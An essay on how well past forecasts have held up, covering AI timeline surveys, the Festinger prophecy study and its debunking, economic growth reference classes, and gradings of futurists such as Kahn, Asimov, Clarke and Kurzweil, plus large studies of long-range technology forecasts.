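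The law may still hold for other predictions. AI Impacts points out that mind uploading would save someone from death fairly directly, while human-level AI might not. Kevin Kelly's small search for predictions of the Singularity supported only a much weaker version of the law, that many people expect the Singularity within their lifetime. That is weak evidence of wishful thinking, because a 45-year-old who expects to live to 80 will place any twenty-year prediction within her lifetime, however she feels about death.

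Armstrong and Sotala did find that about a third of the timelines, 34 out of 95, put AI between 16 and 25 years away. One suggested explanation is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove her wrong during her career. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

They also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical timelines, as if neither group knew anything special. That finding was a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had almost certainly misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so some people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field:

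| Predictor's field | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI research | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI research | 27% | 23% |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 50% |

People who work on human-level AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may choose dates that make their work look urgent, or people who already expect it soon may go to work on it, which is the selection effect that Narayanan and Kapoor worried about. The result fits both explanations equally well, and Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. The mistake doesn't affect the lifetime test, which didn't use that column.

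AI Impacts also suggests testing for wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. If hope influences forecasts, optimists should predict earlier dates than pessimists.

### Do believers hold on after the date has passed?

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group undercover. According to their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the group had done little to attract recruits before the date. When no saucer came, Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her committed followers then believed more firmly and began spreading the word. Festinger attributed this to cognitive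 dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy may find it easier to explain the failure away than to admit the mistake.

People have used the story ever since to explain why believers can't learn from failed predictions. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly argues that the story's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. He worked partly from Festinger's papers, which became available in early 2025, according to the history website Bunk.

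Those papers and old UFO magazines show that Martin's group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and her most important follower, had written to magazines about her messages and planned a book of them. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on the date. Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots who called in early December, and the book presents this as part of a period of little recruiting. On December 18 she spent an hour and a half doing the same with an Air Force sergeant, and the book presents this as an example of how hard the group was recruiting.

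Riecken also helped to produce the new message. The group believed he had a special spiritual role and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed members to admit the failure, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had given up almost everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

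The new belief didn't last long. The group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in any of them. He also found no record that Laughead and his wife either formally gave up the prophecy or kept promoting it.

The historian Aaron Gulyas thinks Kelly's focus on recruiting is too narrow. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the flood failed to come. He also thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance can hold even if its most famous case study is bad, which seems right. A commenter in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noted the irony that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues saw their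 own prediction fail, explained away the evidence and set out to convert the world.

Researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of Martin's group, so other groups are better evidence. Lorne Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed several decades of research and concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that scholars can study survivors much more easily than groups that vanished. Even in the published cases, he says, the most common outcome is that the group dies. Groups that rely on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on one person's revelations.

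So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that a failed prediction strengthens belief. But Gulyas's point fits a familiar pattern in technology, in which people drop a date but keep the expectation behind it, as happened with Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of longer life.

A forecaster can reasonably keep expecting an event after the predicted date passes, depending on how much of her confidence rested on that date. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, spread evenly over ten decades. After one decade without it, she should lower her estimate only slightly, from 50% to 45/95, or about 47%, for the rest of the century. Another forecaster gives it a 90% chance of arriving within a decade, a 5% chance of arriving later and a 5% chance of never arriving. If the decade passes without it, her estimate that it will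 ever arrive should fall from 95% to 50%. If she moves the date and remains 95% sure, she is doing what Festinger thought Martin's followers did.

### Hope, fear and denial

Torres argues that people who fear AI and people who welcome it are both religious, and calls their quarrel a "clash of eschatologies", meaning a clash between rival accounts of the last days. People on each side also accuse the other of being religious. Andreessen, whose own manifesto reads like a creed, blamed an "apocalypse cult" after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive in 2026.

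A need for comfort can't easily explain both hopeful and fearful predictions about AI. A person who hopes that AI will make her immortal may be consoling herself, but one who expects it to kill her children isn't. A critic can reply that fear brings status or a sense of purpose instead, and for some people it surely does. But if hope shows a need for comfort and fear shows a need for importance, no prediction could count against the theory, and it would have the same fault as a prophecy. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books made the same complaint about Noble, saying that he called any attempt to improve the world "perfectionist" and any fear of nuclear war "apocalyptic", however rational, so his argument became "virtually self-confirming".

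If motives discredit people who predict transformation, they can discredit sceptics too, because the belief that human minds are special and that life will go on as before is comforting. Alan Turing noticed this in 1950, when he listed objections to the idea of thinking machines. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe they are impossible. Another was that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to humans and not to machines. The belief that machines will never think therefore also has religious origins, but that doesn't make it false.

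Confident denials have also failed. *The End Is A.I.*, a Popular Science article from about 2014, called the Singularity a rapture for nerds and a matter of faith. In it, the technologist Ramez Naam said that AI was not "trending towards general AI" and that engineers were only building better specialised systems. Naam had good examples, such as Deep Blue, which could play chess but nothing else. Within ten years, though, single language models could write poetry, explain jokes and program computers. This shows that someone can recognise the religious features of a prediction and still misjudge where the technology is going, though it doesn't prove Vinge right.

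A forecaster who always says "not this decade" will usually be right, because in most decades nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution begins. That makes doubt a sensible starting point, but it doesn't justify certainty. Nobody can confirm a claim that something will never happen, because the claim has no end date.

### Failed apocalypses or jumps in growth

The reference class determines how much doubt to start with, and the two sides choose very different ones. Sceptics compare predictions of transformation with all past predictions that the world was about to end. Suppose someone collects 200 of these, and all failed. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that has never happened in n trials as 1/(n + 2), which gives the next such prediction about a 0.5% chance of being right.

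This count is a little unfair to predictions of extinction, because nobody would be around to record one that came true. That problem doesn't apply to predictions of paradise or of a great change that people would survive. The bigger problem is that many of the 200 would come from scripture or private revelation. Grouping a forecast based on measured trends with those assumes that it is no better grounded, which is the point in dispute.

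Robin Hanson prefers to look at past jumps in economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became more than 250 times faster in the first jump and 60 times faster in the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. This projection extends a pattern that has already occurred twice, though it sounds as strange as any prophecy.

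Two cases are very few, and the result depends on how one measures time. Two jumps in about ten thousand years suggest a 2% chance per century. Hanson measures time in doublings of the economy. The farming economy doubled about eleven times before industry took over, and world output has doubled about seven times since 1800, so by his measure another jump could come this century. The dates may also be partly accidental, as the example of Europe's coal suggests. Armstrong and Sotala found that Hanson's pattern conflicts with many plausible views of how societies develop, while Moore's law seems to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of a great catastrophe.

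Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that believers in transformation shouldn't bear the whole burden of proof, because the present is already very unusual. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁷⁰, which is probably more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down, stop or collapse at some point, and it may speed up first. This is a good argument against assuming that today's growth is normal, but it doesn't show that anything special will happen this century. Karnofsky now works for the AI company Anthropic, and his wife is its president, which is a reason to be careful with his judgement but doesn't affect the calculation.

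Someone who can't decide between the reference classes might take a weighted average. If she gives 90% weight to the failed apocalypses, which imply a 0.5% chance of transformation this century, and 10% to a growth model that implies a 50% chance, her estimate is about 5.5%. Nearly all of it comes from the growth model, which she considers unlikely. A sceptic can fairly object that the estimate mostly reflects how much weight she gave one speculative theory, and a believer can reply that ignoring the theory takes more confidence than anyone should have.

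It would be better to group predictions by how people arrived at them than by how they sound. A forecast that extends a price trend is most comparable to other forecasts made that way, and a researcher's feeling that AI is twenty years away is most comparable to similar feelings among earlier researchers, whose record is poor. According to Popular Science, the computer scientist Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected human-level AI in three to eight years.

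These failures differ from Martin's flood because a dated prediction about machines can be wrong about the timing but right about what is possible, which is rare for a prophecy of the end of the world. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and one did, thirty years after his deadline. But an error of thirty years was serious for someone who had to decide in 1957 whether to prepare for such machines.

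## How the predictions of well-known futurists turned out

Herbert Simon's and Marvin Minsky's predictions about chess and human-level AI all missed their dates. If a grader ignores the dates, the chess prediction was right and the predictions of human-level AI could still come true. But a grader who ignores dates can never mark a prediction that something will happen as wrong.

The strict rule also has a fault, because it gives Simon's chess prediction, which came true late, the same mark as a prediction of something impossible. Anyone who grades futurists' old predictions has to decide how to score those that were vague, came true late or were only half right, and graders have made very different choices.

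### Kahn and Wiener on the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which established Kahn, until then a nuclear strategist, as a leading professional futurist. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked the list with the help of eight judges.

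The judges had industrial and academic experience in a range of sciences, and they worked independently. According to Muehlhauser's (2017) account for Open Philanthropy, they marked each forecast from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one, 3 for one that might still come true, 4 for a wrong one, and 5 for one that left them wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 did. The judges gave some of their best marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives.

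Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication passed, but no more than about 50% passed in any other field, including aerospace, defence, health and materials.

Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already improving steadily in 1967, and anyone could see it. People could do more complicated things as the equipment became more capable, and falling prices let more people experiment with it. What they learned kept the improvement going. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similar trends.

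This explanation fits the evidence from price records, but Albright came up with it after seeing the results, to explain the success of a single field. Some of the computing forecasts may also have been easier to satisfy. For example, "pervasive business use of computers" sets no threshold, whereas a forecast of hibernation for months has a clear test.

A forecaster also can't infer from a falling price how people will use the product. The futurist Patrick Dixon, whose 1998 book *Futurewise* Luu graded, expected phone lines to keep getting cheaper, which they did. He concluded that households would soon have many of them. People bought mobile phones instead, although Dixon had also predicted their rise.

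Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, which could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they considered most of them likely. Muehlhauser found a clue in the book's next list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one in favour, is a probability of 83%, so they must have given everything on the first list a higher chance than that.

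Suppose they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance. With 45 successes, their Brier score would be

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. The list could still have been useful to someone who ignored the stated confidence and wanted to know which inventions to watch. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were, so there is no baseline to compare 45% with.

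### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought hard about future technology but were famous for something other than being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the predictions in their essays, interviews and non-fiction books, but not in their fiction.

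In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files covering roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, searched them for predictions involving technology, and hired contractors to help score the predictions. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed they had the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

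The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. It shows how many came true out of those that Arb marked either right or wrong. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| About technology alone | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
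| Difficult, about technology alone, and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

All three were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how technology would affect the economy or culture. Subtracting the second row from the first gives hit rates for the economic and cultural predictions of 32% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 19% for Heinlein. *Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post based on wide reading of old predictions, gives the same impression. It says futurists have a good sense of what will be feasible, but are often too optimistic about when it will arrive and show little ability to foresee its effects on society or which inventions will sell.

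Heinlein's predictions that were rated difficult failed more often than his others, as one would expect. But Asimov was right about 48% of his difficult predictions and 42% of the others, and Clarke was right about 58% and 45%. These differences could easily be due to chance. The ratings may also be poor measures of difficulty, because the scorers had to guess, decades later, how far a prediction had departed from what people believed at the time.

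The best predictions are impressive, though. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed trip would be in planning. He also wrote that people would study documents and read books on the screens of their phones. But he thought vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1964 that in perhaps fifty years people could contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and do business from Bali as easily as from London. But in 1949 he had expected to see robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983.

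Heinlein's record looks worse on a close reading. Karnofsky found many of Heinlein's correct predictions obvious, such as that nobody would have invented time travel. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions had to be correct.

Graders can also be too harsh. The language of the 1950s makes ordinary things sound preposterous, and Leech, who worked on the study for Arb, often smirked at a claim before realising that it had come true under a different name.

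Another grader using the same rules might also have given different marks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten of the predictions Arb had extracted matched ones the model found, and seven of those ten got the same score from both. The model's scores were generally harsher, even after Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring them closer to Arb's.

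### Five gradings of Ray Kurzweil

Assessments of Ray Kurzweil's predictions differ much more. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions he made in the 1990s. According to *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another futurist, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 86%, the figure his supporters usually quote.

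Dissatisfied with existing ratings of Kurzweil's predictions, Armstrong (2013) recruited volunteers to grade them for *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or "cannot decide". A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded the predictions separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

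Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions in support of the 86% figure. Luu therefore graded that list and found 4 of 59 predictions correct.

| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 147 from the 1990s | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
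| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

"Right" here includes predictions that Kurzweil rated essentially correct and those that volunteers rated weakly true. The remaining predictions were partly correct or too unclear to judge.

Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depended on the credibility of his vision. Other futurists have also been kind to themselves. The one who reported Kurzweil's figures had reviewed his own forecasts and found 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. Luu mentions another who gave himself 5 out of 10, while most of the readers who commented gave him 0 or, at best, 1. (Steve Yegge, whose predictions about software did well, thought people had marked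 him too generously.)

The 7% and the 86% also come from different sets of predictions. Most of the predictions Luu graded were about 2019, and the volunteers gave Kurzweil much lower marks for 2019 than for 2009. Luu's list also leaves out some of Kurzweil's clearest successes and failures, including his 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000 (it happened in 1997) and his failed predictions about life expectancy.

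Kurzweil and the people who graded his book's predictions for 2009 must have disagreed mostly because they read the predictions differently and held different beliefs about the technology of 2009. Different lists can't explain the gap between their scores, and leniency about dates can explain only part of it. According to Diamandis, the 12 "essentially correct" predictions were those that came true a year or two late, and without them Kurzweil's own score would still be 78%.

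One prediction for that year was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This appears as two predictions in Armstrong's list. One of the volunteers marked the first false and the second true, so the forecast scored 50% even though it failed in the only part that mattered. The Wikipedia list has a single prediction of intelligent roads and driverless cars, without the safe remark about local roads, so a grader using it would give no credit.

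Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because the "and" required all four sizes to exist, and only the book-sized computers did. A grader who gave partial credit would call it a quarter right. Someone who counted any chip as a computer might call it mostly right, since many bank cards already had chips. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* complained that Kurzweil used "computer" in an unusually broad sense.

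The date does matter for other predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in all fields of the arts. Luu judged this arguably true in a technical sense but not close to true in spirit. Programs that paint pictures and write songs became common within a few years of 2019, so a grader who allowed five extra years would probably mark the prediction right. That grader would have to allow every other prediction the same five years, and most of Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality would still fail.

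Those failures also show why it's misleading to treat 105 statements as 105 independent tests. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the predictions for 2019 false, and all five were about people seeing or touching one another through virtual reality. Kurzweil lost at least five marks for one mistake about how fast that technology would advance. If he had been right, he would have gained several marks for a single insight.

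None of these graders knew what score an ordinary person would have got. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were specific and most specific claims about the future are false. But some of the correct predictions were easy to make. Of the predictions for 2019, the volunteers gave their best average mark to the prediction that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Luu thought Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be boring, such as that the world economy would not collapse. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested asking non-experts which of a futurist's new predictions they agree with, then checking whether the futurist does better. That would provide a baseline, but only for predictions whose outcomes aren't yet known.

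### Kaku, Toffler, Naisbitt and Ehrlich

Luu took a group of futurists, including Kurzweil, from a Wikipedia list so that he couldn't choose people who suited his argument. He read predictions literally, counted near misses as wrong, and left out anything that said only that something "may" happen. Dixon did best under these rules, with 8 of 79 predictions correct, or 10%.

The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, or 6% if a half-right prediction counts as right. The score covers only about the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*, because Luu stopped reading there. Kaku had called Kurzweil's forecasts preposterous and thought his own would do better because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists. He expected microprocessors to cost one cent by 2010 and a tenth of a cent by 2020, and many of his other predictions depended on this. Luu generously counted those together as a single mistake.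 He was stricter about Kaku's prediction that by 2020 we would talk to our appliances and they would talk back. Luu thought the general direction was right but marked the prediction wrong because Kaku implied that everyone would do this.

A literal reading can also help a futurist. Dixon wrote that digital cameras would rival film by 2020. They did so many years earlier, so Dixon had badly underestimated them. Luu still counted the prediction as correct because it was true as written.

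Most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score. In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler asked readers to imagine the word "probably" before every "will", and to treat his dates with caution. He did predict that people would colonise the ocean long before 2000, and that temporary teams would replace bureaucracies between 1995 and 2020. For *Megatrends* (1982), Naisbitt's firm analysed more than two million local newspaper articles over twelve years. Luu thought the book gave a better general sense of the future than most of the others, especially in the chapter on the move from industry to information. But the one concrete prediction he found, about the price of a home computer system in 2000, appeared to be wrong. Naisbitt may deserve some credit for the general picture, although a vague picture is much easier to get right.

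The physicist Gerard O'Neill thought earlier futurists had overestimated social change and underestimated technology, especially space flight. To avoid repeating their mistake, he predicted rapid progress in space in his 1981 book *2081*, with many colonies there by about 2010 and more under construction every year. He had found a real error in older predictions, but progress in space travel was slowing down when he corrected for it.

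These writers were all mainly optimists, but the best-known pessimist did no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the prediction that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", and said it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines in the 1970s killed far fewer people than that, and the death rate fell.

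Ehrlich said that the famines would come in spite of any crash programmes that people started at the time, so his prediction was wrong even if the warning helped to prevent the disaster by encouraging governments to grow more food.

When the famines didn't arrive, Ehrlich changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s" in the opening of the book. In 1990 he published another book with even more dire predictions. Later he denied that he and his wife Anne had ever made predictions, saying they had only followed the United Nations' population projections. His original claim was a forecast that anyone could check, because it gave a number and a decade. By moving the date and then denying he had made a prediction, Ehrlich ensured that no outcome could count against him.

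### Is the record fine or poor?

Karnofsky thinks the record of past futurists looks "fine". He rates Asimov as quite impressive, Clarke as fairly solid, and even Kurzweil as somewhere between mediocre and fine. He thinks Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but treats that as separate from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He says the "Big Three" of science fiction were mostly guessing casually, without stating probabilities or weighing counterarguments, while people who forecast transformative AI have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and trained themselves in calibration. He expects their forecasts to be better, and argues that they would be worth taking seriously even with a record like Asimov's. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which produced some of those reports.

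Luu thinks that the record is poor, that Karnofsky repeatedly described it as better than it was, and that today's forecasters use the same methods that failed before, with probabilities added. Some of his objections are factual and can be checked.

Luu found that Arb had scored some statements as "unambiguously right" although they hardly predicted anything. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Another said that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well" be used to the fullest. Luu is right that such statements shouldn't count as successes. Nobody has regraded the whole collection without them, so it isn't clear how far the hit rates would fall.

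Luu also objects to how Karnofsky used the volunteers' gradings of Kurzweil. Karnofsky reports that 52% of the predictions for 2019 were false, but this figure is the share of all individual ratings that said "false". Luu calls such totals meaningless because volunteers could skip predictions. He prefers to average the ratings for each prediction and round the result. By this method, only 3 of the 105 predictions count as true, whereas 12% of the individual ratings said "true".

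But averaging makes clear failures rarer as well as clear successes, because an average on a five-point scale reaches either end only when nearly everyone agrees. By Luu's method, only 32 of the 105 predictions, or 30%, count as false, compared with 52% of the individual ratings. Skipping was also a minor problem in 2019, when 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every prediction. Leaving out the four who had skipped around did not change the rounded percentages. The objection is stronger for 2009, when by Luu's count the volunteers gave 506 ratings, or about three per prediction.

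A third factual question is whether today's methods are better. Luu's main example is Bio Anchors, a report for Open Philanthropy that used the amount of computing transformative AI might need to estimate when it would arrive. Karnofsky summarised its estimates as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Luu points out that the results depend heavily on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. If it gets no cheaper, the model gives a 34% chance by 2100, and with unlimited free computing it gives 88%. He says the estimate of future improvement came from someone without deep expertise in computer hardware and was based on little evidence.

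A simple calculation shows how much depends on that estimate. If the two extremes were the only possibilities, a forecaster would have to give the optimistic one a weight of w such that

88w + 34(1 − w) = 80

which makes w about 0.85. In reality most of the possibilities lie in between, but an answer of 80% still requires a lot of confidence that computing will keep getting cheaper. Luu would put more faith in someone who said "80%" from intuition, because that person would at least be open about guessing. This goes too far. A model that depends on one doubtful number tells readers which number to question, and they can put in their own. Luu's criticism of the report is itself an example, since he could make it only because the report had set out its assumptions.

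Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about standards, since Luu counts a near miss as a miss, while Karnofsky leaves it out. The choice makes a fairly small difference for the three science fiction writers, who together got 171 predictions right and 218 wrong, a hit rate of 44%. Counting all 69 of their ambiguous or nearly right predictions as wrong would lower the rate to 37%. The choice matters much more for Kurzweil, because the volunteers often called his predictions weakly true or weakly false.

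Luu criticises futurists for too much certainty but doesn't score predictions that say "may", so his rules also make it hard for a futurist to get credit for being unsure. Leaving out these predictions is reasonable, because a prediction that something may happen is compatible with any outcome. Futurists could have expressed uncertainty and still been scored if they had stated probabilities, as weather forecasters do, but hardly any did.

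Luu uses the record to ask whether anyone should rely on these futurists, while Karnofsky uses it to ask whether long-range prediction is possible at all. The same record can support a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions so bold that only two would come true by luck, and ten do. Anyone who acts on them will be wrong nine times out of ten, even though they come true five times as often as they would by luck.

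That defence works only if the bold predictions are the ones that came true. Luu describes a futurist who made 40 boring predictions and 22 wild ones, and was right about seven of the boring ones and none of the wild ones. Such a person deserves no extra credit for boldness, and Luu thinks Kurzweil's record looks like this. Asimov's record is better evidence for Karnofsky's view, because he was right about half of the predictions that Arb considered difficult. But there were only 21 of those, and Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for calling a record fine or bad.

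Luu calls the probabilities in modern forecasts "window dressing" when the reasoning behind them is weak, but they will make those forecasts easier to grade. Muehlhauser had to use a different list to work out what Kahn and Wiener meant by "very likely", while a forecast of 10% by 2036 won't need that interpretation. A single result won't show whether 10% was a sensible estimate, which is one reason to look at large numbers of forecasts instead of those of a few famous people.

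## What large collections of old forecasts show

Three studies of long-range forecasts found success rates of 14%, 35% and 76%. These results differ almost as much as those of Kurzweil's graders, even though grading hundreds of forecasts from many sources should reduce the influence of any one gifted or foolish futurist.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues graded forecasts for the US Department of Defense in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, who had also worked on the earlier study, applied much the same method to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines what writers in the 1990s expected armies to have by 2020.

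| Study | Forecasts graded | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fye and colleagues | about 310 | 1–5 | Event close to the predicted date | 38% |
| | | 6–10 | Same | 39% |
| | | 11–20 | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### The 14% figure

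Fye and colleagues took forecasts from scientific papers, industry groups and government reports. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the sample size as 310. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, with an allowed error in either direction of 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. If a 1980 forecast predicted something for 2000, it had to happen between 1994 and 2006, so the forecast failed if it happened in 1990 or never happened at all.

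Fye and colleagues recorded nine attributes of each forecast, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement. But expert judgement produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, so the researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

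Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts with horizons of more than 20 years as outliers. The 14% therefore covers forecasts made 11 to 20 years ahead and isn't evidence about longer horizons.

In 2012, the same group extended the work to 1,055 checked forecasts. Short-range forecasts again did better than longer ones, according to the blog post *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*, but the researchers couldn't build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes.

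### A follow-up on long-range forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy and registered the plan publicly before the grading began. He picked documents whose authors seemed careful because they had tried to say what was likely, admitted that long-range forecasting is hard, and wrote for a serious audience. Mullins's team used 16 of these, including *The Limits to Growth*, Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* and Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study.

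The table gives her results for the five main methods. Another 15 forecasts used other methods.

| Method | Successful forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 (48%) |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 (41%) |
| Models | 41 of 109 (38%) |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 (30%) |
| Expert judgement | 10 of 61 (16%) |

Trends did better than experts, but it's hard to say how much the method mattered, because success rates differed more between documents that used the same method than between methods. Among the quantitative trend forecasts, 19 of 28 succeeded in one NASA study but only 2 of 10 in a study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. All the qualitative trend forecasts came from another NASA document. All but one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, so the 16% mostly reflects that study.

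The follow-up also does not support the idea that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Excluding extreme errors, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts described events that had happened at all, compared with 52 of 78 quantitative trend forecasts.

Mullins found no significant difference in success rates between horizons. The rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. If forecasters had missed by the same number of years at every horizon, longer forecasts should have succeeded more often. The flat success rate suggests that they missed by more years as the horizon lengthened.

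She also reported that forecasters were as likely to expect events too early as too late. This comparison can only include events that have happened, so it leaves out 187 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. Anyone who predicted something that still hasn't arrived was too optimistic, but the average omits those errors.

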